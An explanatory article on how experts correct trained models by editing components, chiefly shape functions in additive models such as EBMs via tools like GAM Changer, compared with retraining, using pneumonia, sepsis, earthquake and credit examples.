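# Correcting a trained model by hand: expert edits to its components compared with retraining

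## What it means to correct part of a trained model

A machine-learning model is a function whose internal numbers a computer has fitted to examples. An expert in the subject can sometimes recognise a mistake in the fitted function. People can then either change the faulty part directly and leave the rest of the model alone, or retrain the model on different data or under different rules. Research on direct correction has focused on additive models, whose parts a person can read off a graph, and neural networks, whose parts are mostly unreadable.

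The standard example is a project from the mid-1990s in which US researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a newer, additive model to one of the project's datasets and found the same pattern.

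Patients with asthma did die less often in the data. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the records, which cover 14,199 inpatients from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports the project doctors' explanation that patients with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and reach care faster, and that hospitals probably send many of them straight to intensive care. This explanation is clinical judgement rather than measurement, but it fits the records.

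The prediction becomes a problem when a hospital uses it to decide admissions. To apply inpatient records to that decision, the 1997 study relied on an explicit assumption that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. The assumption fails for patients with asthma. If the doctors are right, these patients have a low death rate because of their treatment, and a hospital that sent them home because of that low rate would be withholding the treatment that kept them alive.

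The project's most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset its AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived) was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still chose not to use the network on patients because, as Caruana and colleagues explain, they knew ways to repair the asthma problem but could not tell what else the network had learned. The worry had some basis, since Caruana and colleagues' readable 2015 model also assigned a lower risk of death to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s.

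### Additive models and neural networks

An additive model predicts by adding up separate contributions, one from each input feature, where a feature is a recorded property of a case such as age or body temperature. Its general form is

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fk(xk)

Here x1 to xk are the values of the k features, y is the outcome, and b0 is a constant baseline. E[y] is the expected value of the outcome, which is the probability of the outcome when it is yes-or-no, such as death. Each f is a shape function, which takes the value of one feature and returns that feature's contribution to the prediction. Some additive models also contain interaction terms, which are functions of two features. The 2015 pneumonia model had 46 single-feature functions and 10 interaction terms.

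The link function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. For a yes-or-no outcome, the scale is log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1-p), where p is the probability. Using log-odds lets the sum be any number while keeping the probability between 0 and 1. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and one of 10% has log-odds of about -2.2. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a patient's risk from 10% to roughly 23%.

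Much current work uses a version called the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns its shape functions by boosting, which means adding up many small decision trees that each remove a little of the error left by the earlier ones. According to InterpretML's software documentation, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, each finished shape function works as a lookup table. To make a prediction, the program looks up the number for the patient's age, does the same for every other feature and adds the results.

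The table for asthma has only two entries, yes and no. In an invented example, "yes" contributes -0.5, so a patient whose predicted risk would otherwise be 10% gets a prediction of about 6%. If an editor changes the entry to 0, the prediction returns to 10%. Changing it to +0.5 raises the prediction to about 15%. Caruana and colleagues proposed both kinds of repair, deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

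A neural network has layers of simple units, called neurons, instead of such a table. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

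A single weight has no meaning on its own because its effect depends on the weights before and after it, and because it also helps compute answers to unrelated questions. Whole neurons can sometimes be interpreted. Barez and colleagues describe early studies that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets or line length. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. (A "feature" here is a property the network has come to represent, such as "is written in French", not a column in a table of patients.) A layer of 1,000 units has room for at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If the network stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, so a measurement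 along one of them is also affected by others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives this interference as one reason the effect of an intervention is hard to predict.

### The ways to correct a model

A component here means any part of a trained model that someone can change separately. It can be a shape function, a single readable coefficient, an internal feature or a weight matrix (a rectangular grid of weights). There are four main ways to make a correction.

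| Way | What changes | Who usually does it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component edit | One readable component, by hand | A domain expert, often working with a data scientist | A model with readable parts, and some cases on which to check the effect |
| Weight edit | A few of a neural network's weights, by a computed amount | A machine-learning researcher or engineer | Access to the weights and a statement of the new fact; modest computing power |
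| Fine-tuning | Potentially all the weights, through further training | The developer's engineers, or a customer adapting the model | Examples of the wanted behaviour; more computing power |
| Retraining | The whole model, fitted again from the start | The team that built it | The full training data, with changed data, features or constraints; the computing power of the original training |

*Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes corrections by whether they change the data, the loss or the parameters. Training picks the parameters θ (the model's internal numbers) that minimise the total loss, Σ L(x, y; θ), over the examples (x, y) in a dataset D, where L measures how wrong the model is on one example. In the paper's example, a public official asks that a project's chance of funding should rise with the population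 it serves. A practitioner can add or remove examples until the data show this, add a penalty to the loss for models that violate it, or allow only parameters that satisfy it. Fine-tuning and most retraining change the data or the loss, while component edits and weight edits change the parameters directly.

The official in this example does not edit the model. Chen and colleagues distinguish the expert, who knows what is wrong, from the practitioner, who has to turn the complaint into a technical change, and information can be lost between them. A component edit makes the process more direct, since a doctor can look at the graph for asthma and say where the line should go. Many organisations still make such corrections by retraining. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) interviewed seven data scientists. Most said they already dealt with strange patterns by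 changing which features went into the model, and in one case a legal compliance team chose the features.

The asthma problem shows why retraining can be awkward even when it takes little compute. Caruana and colleagues list three ways the 1990s team could have retrained the neural network. The team could have left out the patients with asthma, but then the model would have had no evidence about them. It could have removed the asthma feature, but Caruana later argued that removing such variables does not solve the problem. This is probably because other recorded features correlate with asthma and can carry part of the same pattern. Finally, it could have relabelled every patient with asthma as having died, which would have taught the model that these patients are in danger but would also have confused intensive care with death.

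Another option is to collect better data and train a new model. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) built new models from 2,287 patients, including people treated outside hospital. The models predicted a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or similar emergencies. Under that definition, a patient who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care counts as having had a dire outcome. The researchers reasoned that doctors consider more than mortality when deciding where to treat someone; they did not present the change as a repair for asthma. Collecting the records took a separate study at five medical institutions, which lasted two and a half years.

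The reason to correct a model directly differs between the two kinds of model. An additive model with 46 features takes little computing power to refit, but any model fitted to the same records will learn the same pattern again, so experts edit it by hand. With a large language model, saving computing power matters much more. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, a 2025 paper on weight edits, includes low computing requirements among its aims, along with changing the answers to related questions and leaving the answers to unrelated ones unchanged.

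### Scope, generality, locality and durability

The edit scope is the set of inputs whose outputs the editor means to change. For the pneumonia model, it is every patient with asthma. For a language model that still identifies a country's former prime minister as the current one, it is every question whose answer depends on who holds the office now.

Generality is the degree to which the correction holds throughout the scope. An engineer may edit the language model with the question "Who is the prime minister?" and then find that the model still gives the old name when asked "Who leads the government?" Papers on weight edits usually score the exact question separately as reliability and use generality only for rewordings, as *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) does. In the pneumonia model, a changed entry for asthma affects every patient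 whose record contains "yes" in that column. It misses patients whose charts omitted their asthma, because the 1997 database recorded unmentioned findings the same way as normal ones.

Locality is the degree to which an edit leaves outputs outside its scope unchanged. For language models, researchers commonly measure it as the share of unrelated questions x for which f_edited(x) = f_original(x). A correction to one country's prime minister is less local if it also changes the answer for a neighbouring country. In an additive model, one can work out locality from the formula. Changing only the "yes" entry for asthma does not change the prediction for any patient recorded as "no". Deleting the whole asthma term is slightly less local. Caruana and colleagues centre each term so that its contributions average zero over the training patients. If the "yes" entry is negative, the "no" entry must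 therefore be slightly positive, and deleting the term removes that small amount from the prediction for every patient recorded as "no".

Durability is how well a correction survives later edits, fine-tuning or retraining. If the hospital refits its pneumonia model on next year's records, and those records contain the same pattern, the negative entry for asthma will come back unless someone repeats the edit. Weight edits can fail sooner. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one of two test conditions, the reliability of an editing method called ROME fell from 0.83 after one edit to 0.06 after fifty. Another method, AlphaEdit, started at 0.86 in the same condition and was still at 0.84 after a hundred edits.

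### Whether the edit works and whether it is right

Reliability, generality and locality all compare the edited model with the editor's instructions. An edit that made a language model name the wrong prime minister, however the question is worded and with no side effects, would get full marks on all three. Checking whether the editor asked for the right thing requires evidence from outside the model.

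Whether removing the asthma pattern from the pneumonia model counts as a correction depends first on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurance company setting aside money for patients' future care would want to keep the pattern, because it makes the forecast of deaths more accurate. A hospital deciding whom to admit would want it removed. The usual test, accuracy on patients held back from training, suits the insurer's purpose. The asthma patients in that group received the same intensive treatment as those in the training data, so an edit that makes the model safer for admissions may well lower its score.

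Evidence on how patients with asthma fare at home would settle the matter. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues described the ideal dataset as one from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but they judged such a trial unethical. They suggested randomly assigning clinicians instead, giving only some of them access to the model's predictions, and comparing how their patients did. Without such results, an editor has to use judgement to choose a number. Wang and colleagues, who later edited the asthma term by hand with a physician, set its effect to zero and noted that one might argue for a higher risk.

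Not every surprising pattern calls for a correction. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of Covid-19 patients in Spain, reports that the odds of death for patients with asthma were 0.78 times those of other patients. The association alone cannot show whether the cause is better care, something about the disease or its treatment, or a difference in who gets into the data. Caruana and colleagues suspected that the chronic lung disease and chest pain terms in their model had the same explanation as the asthma term, but they wanted further investigation before anyone removed or redrew them.

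## Editing a shape function in an additive model

In an additive model, an editor can work out what an edit will do to every prediction before making it. Suppose the editor adds a number d to the shape function f_j over some range R of feature j, for example to the risk score for every age from 81 to 86. The model's total score s, measured in log-odds, then changes as follows:

s_new = s + d, if the case's value of feature j lies in R

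s_new = s, otherwise

The shift is exactly d because the score is a sum and the edit changes only one of its terms. Retraining does not guarantee this shift, because it refits all the functions and may alter any of them.

Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, describe editing a shape function as replacing scores in its lookup table. An editor can also change the baseline b0, but this shifts every case's score equally. Mitchell and colleagues point out that raising the baseline is equivalent to lowering the cut-off for a positive prediction.

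The probability p = 1/(1 + e^(-s)) is a nonlinear function of the score s, so an edit's effect on the probability depends on the score before the edit. Suppose a term contributes -0.5 to the scores of three patients. Deleting it raises each score by 0.5 but can raise their probabilities by different amounts.

| Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after | Rise in percentage points |
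|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2.0 | -1.5 | 11.9% | 18.2% | 6.3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 3.0 | 3.5 | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1.8 |

The odds rise by the same factor, about 1.65, for all three patients, but the probabilities rise by very different amounts. A doctor who believes a condition adds ten percentage points to everyone's risk therefore cannot express that belief by changing one entry in the table. Models that predict a quantity can avoid this problem. The EBMs in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) have no link function, so adding d to a term changes the prediction by d.

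### The operations in GAM Changer

People could edit simple additive models long before EBMs existed. Caruana and colleagues note that the logistic regression model from the 1990s pneumonia project also had the asthma problem, and that changing a single weight would have corrected it. Editing a shape function for a continuous feature takes more work, because the software divides the feature into many small ranges, called bins, and stores a score for each. The models that Wang and colleagues edited allowed up to 256 bins per feature. Changing those scores one at a time in code is slow, and it excludes doctors and lawyers who do not program.

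Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer to solve this problem (GAM stands for generalized additive model). They presented a prototype in *GAM Changer* (2021) and the full tool a year later. The tool runs in a web browser and graphs one shape function at a time. The user selects part of the graph with the mouse and chooses an operation from a toolbar. The table below applies the main operations to three invented, equally spaced neighbouring bins with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The bins contain 100, 30 and 10 training cases, so their average score weighted by count is 0.27.

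| Operation | What it does to the selected bins | New scores | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Drags the scores up or down, here all by 0.1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | +0.10 |
| Interpolate | Draws a straight line from the first score to the last | 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 | -0.05 |
| Align left | Gives every bin the first bin's score | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | -0.07 |
| Align right | Gives every bin the last bin's score | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | +0.03 |
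| Align to average | Gives every bin the weighted average | 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 | 0 |
| Delete | Sets every score to zero | 0, 0, 0 | -0.27 |
| Make monotone (increasing) | Removes every fall with as little change as possible | 0.2, 0.45, 0.45 | 0 |

The last operation uses a method called isotonic regression. scikit-learn's *Isotonic regression*, a page of documentation for a widely used Python library, defines it as a constrained least-squares problem. For an increasing function over bins in order, it is

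minimise Σ w_i (y_i - ŷ_i)², subject to ŷ_1 ≤ ŷ_2 ≤ ŷ_3 ≤ ...

In GAM Changer, y_i is the old score of bin i, ŷ_i is its new score, and the weight w_i is the number of cases in the bin. Changing a score therefore incurs a larger penalty when its bin contains more cases.

A standard way to solve the problem is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which Varoquaux, Tulloch and Lee implement in scikit-learn's source code. The algorithm finds neighbouring bins in the wrong order, replaces their scores with a weighted average, and repeats until no violation remains. In the example, 0.2 followed by 0.5 is already in order, but 0.5 followed by 0.3 is not. Pooling the last two bins gives

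(30 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.3) / (30 + 10) = 0.45

The first bin's score of 0.2 is below the pooled score of 0.45, so the algorithm stops. If the pooled score had been below 0.2, the algorithm would have merged all three bins.

Without weighting by the counts, the pooled score would have been 0.40, halfway between the two old scores. The weighting moves the bin of 30 cases by only 0.05 and the bin of 10 cases by 0.15. The total change, as the formula measures it, is 0.3. Raising the last bin to 0.5 would also make the function increasing, with a total change of 0.4, and lowering the middle bin to 0.3 would give a total of 1.2.

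Isotonic regression suits a graph with a few noisy dips in sparse bins. It is less useful when the mistake is in well-populated bins, as might happen if effective treatment had lowered the death rate of a large group of patients. The method would then preserve most of the mistake.

Programmers can make the same kind of edit in code instead of a graphical tool. InterpretML's *Interpretable Classification*, a worked example for the EBM software, trains a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then makes its age function increasing with one line of code. InterpretML's reference page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* recommends applying this constraint after training rather than during it, and warns that the command does not change interaction terms.

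### What the editor sees while editing

GAM Changer needs a trained model and a sample of cases for testing edits. The cases can come from the training data or a separate set. Three panels beside the graph use these cases to show what an edit has done.

The metric panel recalculates the model's performance after each change. For a yes-or-no model, it shows accuracy, AUC, a version of accuracy that weights both classes equally, and a table of correct and incorrect predictions. The user can calculate these for all cases, for those in the selected part of the graph, or for one category, such as women.

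For every feature other than the one being edited, the feature panel compares the distribution of values among the selected cases with the distribution in the training data. It measures the difference as the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of frequencies. If women made up 50% of all patients but 75% of those selected, the distance for gender would be √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. The panel lists the features with the largest distances first, so someone editing the shape function for age can see that the edit will mostly affect women.

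The history panel records each edit as a snapshot of the model, with a time and a message explaining the change. The user can go back to any earlier version, and has to review and confirm all the edits before saving the model. These features make edits visible and reversible, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users could still overfit the model, introduce a harmful bias or deliberately manipulate its predictions.

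### The sepsis model

A physician on Wang and colleagues' team had trained an additive model to predict which children should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 patients at a large hospital. Seven features were continuous measurements such as temperature and heart rate, and 83 recorded whether a word such as "fever" or "fall" appeared in the stated reason for the child's visit. The model's AUC was 0.865 on held-out patients. Its training target was whether a child had received treatment, so it learned from doctors' decisions and not directly from who had sepsis.

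The physician edited the model on a video call with three other researchers, using 5,000 random training cases to check the effects. The temperature graph was roughly U-shaped, as the physician expected, because fever and very low temperature can both be signs of sepsis. But it had a peak near 96°F, and there is no physiological reason for a child at 96°F to be in more danger than one at 95°F. The physician replaced the peak with a straight line from 95 to 96.5°F.

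The risk score was level from 100 to 104°F except for a dip between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that the dip appeared because doctors may wait to see how a child responds to fever medicine, which would push the treatment outside the period the model covers. The physician flattened the dip so that it would not make these children look healthier than they were, and used the monotone operation to remove several smaller dips between 104 and 105.5°F. The physician said that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

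The respiratory rate feature measured how far a child's breathing rate was from normal for the child's age. The risk score fell again when the rate was more than 21 breaths a minute below normal, which made no clinical sense, so the physician flattened that part of the curve. Between 7 and 40 breaths above normal, the score went up and down when it should never have fallen. A straight line would have fixed this but would also have removed a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths above normal. Rates in that range are common in children with bronchiolitis or asthma, who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis, and the team thought the plateau was a real signal. The monotone operation removed the fluctuations and kept the plateau.

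For systolic blood pressure, also measured relative to normal for the child's age, risk peaked at 15 points below normal and declined for lower readings. Only 19 of the 5,000 children had readings more than 20 points below normal, and the team thought those readings were most likely errors. The physician still raised every bin below -15 to a score of 0.38. A jump in risk above +95 also looked like the result of bad readings, but the physician left it in place. Both choices came from a preference for false alarms over missed cases of sepsis, so someone with the same medical knowledge but a different preference could have drawn a different graph. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, because they consider false positives much riskier than false negatives there.

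The team planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance there. The case study shows that a physician can bring a model into line with clinical knowledge in one session, but it reports no patient outcomes, so it does not show whether children receive better care as a result. The held-out records could not show this either, because they contain the same treatment decisions as the training data.

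### The pneumonia model

The second case used the same pneumonia records as Caruana and colleagues' 2015 model. The new model had an AUC of 0.853. This time a machine-learning researcher made the edits after discussion with a physician and two other researchers.

The age graph had two strange features. The risk score fell sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger, and it jumped between 86 and 87, where the predicted probability of death rose by 4.89%. The team gave the oldest patients the same score as slightly younger ones and replaced the jump with a straight line from 81 to 87. They worried that the jump could cause patients aged 81 to 86 to miss care. They also set the effect of asthma to zero.

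Caruana and colleagues had seen both age patterns in their own model. They thought the drop above 100 was probably due to mild overfitting, because few patients were older than 95 and the uncertainty was wide enough to allow for a flat line. They also mentioned that people who live that long may have genetic advantages. They found the jump at 86 harder to explain. Doctors might treat patients over 85 differently in a way that increases deaths, or the jump might be an artefact. The researchers suggested training the model on another sample to see if the jump persisted. Smoothing the curve by hand is quicker, but the editor does not learn which explanation is right.

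The edit above age 100 affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool. It caused the model to wrongly predict death for two patients who had survived, and overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. The feature panel showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

### Why overall accuracy hardly changes

The drop of 0.0004 is simply two patients divided by 5,000. In general,

change in accuracy = (predictions corrected - predictions broken) / all cases

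Among the 28 affected patients, the same two errors lower accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Editing a few bins of one feature leaves most cases untouched, so it barely changes a metric calculated over everyone. Wang and colleagues therefore included an option to measure performance on only the selected cases.

Accuracy also misses most of the edit's effect on the affected cases, because it changes only when a prediction crosses the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, a rise of 0.5 in log-odds changes the predicted class only for patients who started between about 38% and 50%. Few pneumonia patients are in that range. About 11% of them died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would already be 89% accurate. The patient in the earlier example, whose risk rose from 11.9% to 18.2%, would be predicted to survive both before and after the edit. But a hospital that admitted everyone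 with a risk above 15% would admit that patient only after the edit.

AUC measures only how the model ranks patients, without using a cut-off. If an edit adds the same amount d to the score of every patient in a group, the order within the group and the order among everyone else stay the same. AUC can change only through pairs with one patient in the group and one outside it, and a small group contributes few such pairs.

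A stable overall score is weak evidence that an edit is harmless. Wang and colleagues use overall metrics mainly to catch accidents that badly damage the model. They argue that an edited model should be judged by how it performs in its intended use, and that in a hospital an edit would matter if it changed the prediction for even one patient.

### Larger edits

Redrawing several important functions at once does change the overall metrics. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, edited an EBM that predicts where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. They used data on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Their original model predicted a lower risk at sites with groundwater less than 0.7 metres deep, although shallow groundwater makes this movement more likely. The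 training data contained only 21 such sites, and the ground had moved at two of them.

To repair the groundwater function, Hsiao and colleagues sampled 100 points along it, discarded those that contradicted the physics, and fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to the rest. They did the same for the strength of the shaking. For distance to the nearest river, the curve fitted poorly, so they drew a step by hand, reasoning that the ground can move toward a riverbank only if the bank is close. They also replaced parts of three interaction terms.

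Accuracy on test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong, including 78 new false alarms. One of these false alarms was a site 90 metres from the river that had shaken hard and stayed in place. The contribution of the interaction between river distance and shaking to its score went from -3.7 to +3.2, a shift of 6.9 in log-odds, which is enough to multiply the odds by about 1,000.

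Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was right about this site for the wrong reason. They think something missing from the data, such as soil type, probably kept the ground in place, and that the model used the other features to make up for it. This is plausible, but it would also mean that the edit removed a strange pattern that carried real information about Christchurch. The original model is better for predicting which of these sites would move. The edited one might do better in places where the soil differs, but test sites from the same earthquake cannot show that. The case for accepting lower accuracy is weaker here than with asthma, where there is a specific reason to think that the recorded outcomes are misleading for the decision at hand.

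Mitchell and colleagues, by contrast, edited their model because their training labels were too broad. The labels marked all areas of convection, the rising air that produces storms, but the team wanted to find only overshooting tops, the domes of cloud that strong storms push up above their surroundings. They trained the EBM on these labels and then edited it towards the narrower task. In the brightness function, they flattened a spike at low values that came from small low clouds and darker areas. They also stretched the function for cloud texture and shifted it down, so that rough cloud counted for more and slightly rough cloud could count against a detection.

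The edited model found 14.4% of the pixels labelled as convection, up from 7.0%, while the share of its detections that matched a label fell from 51.9% to 48.7%. Mitchell and colleagues say that neither figure measures success at finding overshooting tops. The total number of detections rose from about 29,000 to 63,000 pixels. Lowering the unedited model's cut-off would also have increased detections, so the counts alone don't show how much of the increase came from better-shaped functions and how much from a more permissive model.

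They also found that too much fine-tuning by hand made performance worse. An editor who keeps adjusting a graph to fix particular examples can overfit, just as a training algorithm can. They advise making the first round of edits using only the training data, then checking them on cases that weren't used to choose the edits, and avoiding major changes based on a single example.

### Deletion and calibration

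A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% die. Caruana and colleagues write that an editor can remove any term from their model "without introducing bias to the predictions", because each term averages zero over the training patients. This is nearly true of the average prediction, but not of the predictions for the groups that the deleted term distinguished.

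In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients differ only in whether they have asthma. The baseline score is -2.0, and the model is calibrated. The asthma term contributes -0.45 for the 100 patients with asthma and +0.05 for the other 900, so its average contribution is zero. The table shows how many deaths the model predicts before and after two possible edits.

| Edit | Patients with asthma | Other patients | Total |
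|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 112.1 | 120.0 |
| Delete the whole term | 11.9 | 107.3 | 119.2 |
| Set only the "yes" entry to zero | 11.9 | 112.1 | 124.0 |

Deleting the whole asthma term barely changes the total number of predicted deaths. The total changes slightly because the term averages zero in log-odds, and converting log-odds to probabilities is not linear. The model now predicts four more deaths among patients with asthma than the records contain, which is the purpose of the edit. It also predicts about five fewer deaths than recorded among the other patients, which is an unwanted side effect.

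Setting only the "yes" entry to zero avoids this side effect, but the model then predicts 124 deaths instead of 120. Lowering the baseline would bring the total back to 120, but it would also reduce the predicted risk of all 900 patients without asthma. GAM Changer adjusts the baseline to centre the scores. InterpretML's command for scaling a term leaves the baseline unchanged, so users who want to adjust it must do so themselves. Its monotone command has a setting for how much of any change in the average response passes into the baseline.

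## Correlated features and interaction terms in additive models

Deleting a feature's term from a trained model and retraining the model without that feature may sound like the same correction, but they give different models whenever the feature is correlated with others. A linear model with two features is enough to show why. In an invented example, a risk score y follows

y = 1.0 x1 - 0.8 x2

where x1 measures how breathless a patient is and x2 how severe the patient's asthma is. Both features average zero, and x2 rises by 0.5, on average, for each unit of x1.

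A model fitted to both features learns the coefficients 1.0 and -0.8. If an editor then deletes x2, the coefficient on x1 stays at 1.0. If the team drops x2 from the data and refits, each unit of x1 brings its own effect of 1.0 plus the effect of the half unit of asthma that usually comes with it:

1.0 + (-0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6

Part of the unwanted asthma effect has returned through breathlessness. The next table compares the models' average squared errors when both features have a variance of 1.

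| Model | Coefficient on x1 | Coefficient on x2 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to both features | 1.0 | -0.8 | 0 |
| x2 deleted after training | 1.0 | none | 0.64 |
| x2 dropped, then refitted | 0.6 | none | 0.48 |

The refitted model predicts the recorded outcomes better because it uses breathlessness as a stand-in for asthma, which is what the editor wanted to prevent. A team that compared the two corrections by accuracy on held-out patients would choose the refitted model.

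Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms* (2016) describes the same problem in models that leave out race. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, distinguish the direct effect of race on a prediction from its proxy effects through other inputs. In the example, the direct effect of asthma is -0.8 per unit of x2, and refitting creates a proxy effect of -0.4 per unit of x1.

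Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, considered models that set prices or decide eligibility. The law may prohibit these models from using race, gender or age, but postcodes and credit scores correlate with those variables. Pope and Sydnor proposed a method that can eliminate proxy effects and still predict better than a model without any of the contentious variables. They illustrated it with data from a US system for profiling unemployed workers.

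*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) describes a procedure with the same aim. The developer trains the model on all the features, including the sensitive one, which stops the other features from absorbing its effect. When making predictions, the developer gives everyone the same value for the sensitive feature and adds a constant to the scores, chosen to maximise accuracy on a separate set of cases. In an additive model without interaction terms, this is equivalent to deleting the sensitive feature's term and adjusting the baseline.

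Such methods raise a legal difficulty because they need the protected characteristic during training. Yang and Dobbie report that all commonly used predictive algorithms exclude race, in line with mainstream legal opinion. They argue that also excluding every correlated input would be impractical, because nearly all inputs correlate with race. They tested two statistical corrections on data from New York City's pretrial system, and both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms.

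Studies of dropping a protected feature before training have found inconsistent results. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested this on four policy problems. Dropping the feature reduced disparities somewhat in two, made no difference in a third, and made the models slightly less fair in the fourth, which concerned the mental health of inmates. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) removed gender from a US census dataset used to predict income, and found little change in accuracy or in the disparity between men and women.

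In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found a larger effect in the same census data when they refitted an EBM without sex. The model's loss, which also reflects changes too small to affect accuracy, rose by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. None of these three studies compared refitting with deletion after training, so they show that refitting is unreliable but not that deletion works better.

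### Constraints during training and smoothing afterwards

Correlated features also matter when an expert wants a monotone function, one that never falls or never rises. A developer can impose monotonicity during training, by rejecting any decision-tree split that would violate it, or afterward, by applying isotonic regression to the finished function. *Monotone models*, a public discussion between developers and users of InterpretML's EBM software, records a disagreement over which method is better.

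Caruana, one of the developers, argued that a constraint on only some features can fail without anyone noticing. In his example, a dataset contains two copies of a feature, and only one is constrained. The constrained copy's graph will follow the rule, but the training algorithm can use the other copy to undo it. Suppose that in the data, risk falls by 0.3 over some range of the feature. The constrained copy's graph can stay flat while the other copy's graph falls by 0.3. Both copies always have the same value, so the prediction still falls by 0.3.

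Smoothing after training avoids this compensation because nothing refits the other copy, but it may still remove only part of the pattern. One user trained an EBM on data with a duplicated column and found that each copy was half as important as a comparable feature with no copy. If the model splits the fall of 0.3 in the same way, flattening one copy removes only 0.15, so the editor has to find and smooth both.

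Several users preferred constraints during training. One thought that altering a finished model was "hacky", like replacing every negative prediction with zero, and said that users should deal with correlated features themselves. Another, who worked in a regulated field, needed every feature to be monotone because lenders have to explain refusals. A lender can sensibly tell applicants that their debt is too high, but a U-shaped debt function could also lead to refusals because their debt is too low. Caruana agreed that constraints during training are best when every feature needs one. In the example with two copies, constraining both prevents either from modeling the fall.

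The EBM software now supports both methods. InterpretML's developers advise smoothing after training, except when investigating how the data behave or modelling something that is certain to be monotone, such as some physical systems. They do not list the regulated lender as an exception, although Caruana had accepted that case earlier in the discussion.

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured what constraints during training cost in models that predict whether borrowers will default. He compared constrained and unconstrained models on five public datasets, using three popular programs for boosting decision trees. He defined the cost as

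cost = (AUC without constraints - AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints

He chose each constraint's direction from economic reasoning, so that more debt, for example, could not lower the predicted risk. As a check, he also trained models with every constraint reversed. The results below are for XGBoost, the only program he used to train the reversed models.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | Cost, expected direction | Cost, reversed direction |
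|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |

Across all three programs, constraints in the expected direction reduced AUC by between about zero and 2.9%. The loss was largest on the Polish dataset, which Koklev attributes to constraining many features with a moderate amount of data. The drop in AUC also understated the damage there, because the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, became about 13% worse.

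The large drop in AUC from reversed constraints limits how far Caruana's argument applies. If correlated features could always undo a constraint, reversing its direction would barely lower AUC. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, it lowered AUC by 21.2%, so the remaining features could not make up for the constrained ones. A small drop from constraints in the expected direction is harder to interpret, because the data may already follow the rule or other features may be undoing the constraint, and AUC would be nearly the same in both cases.

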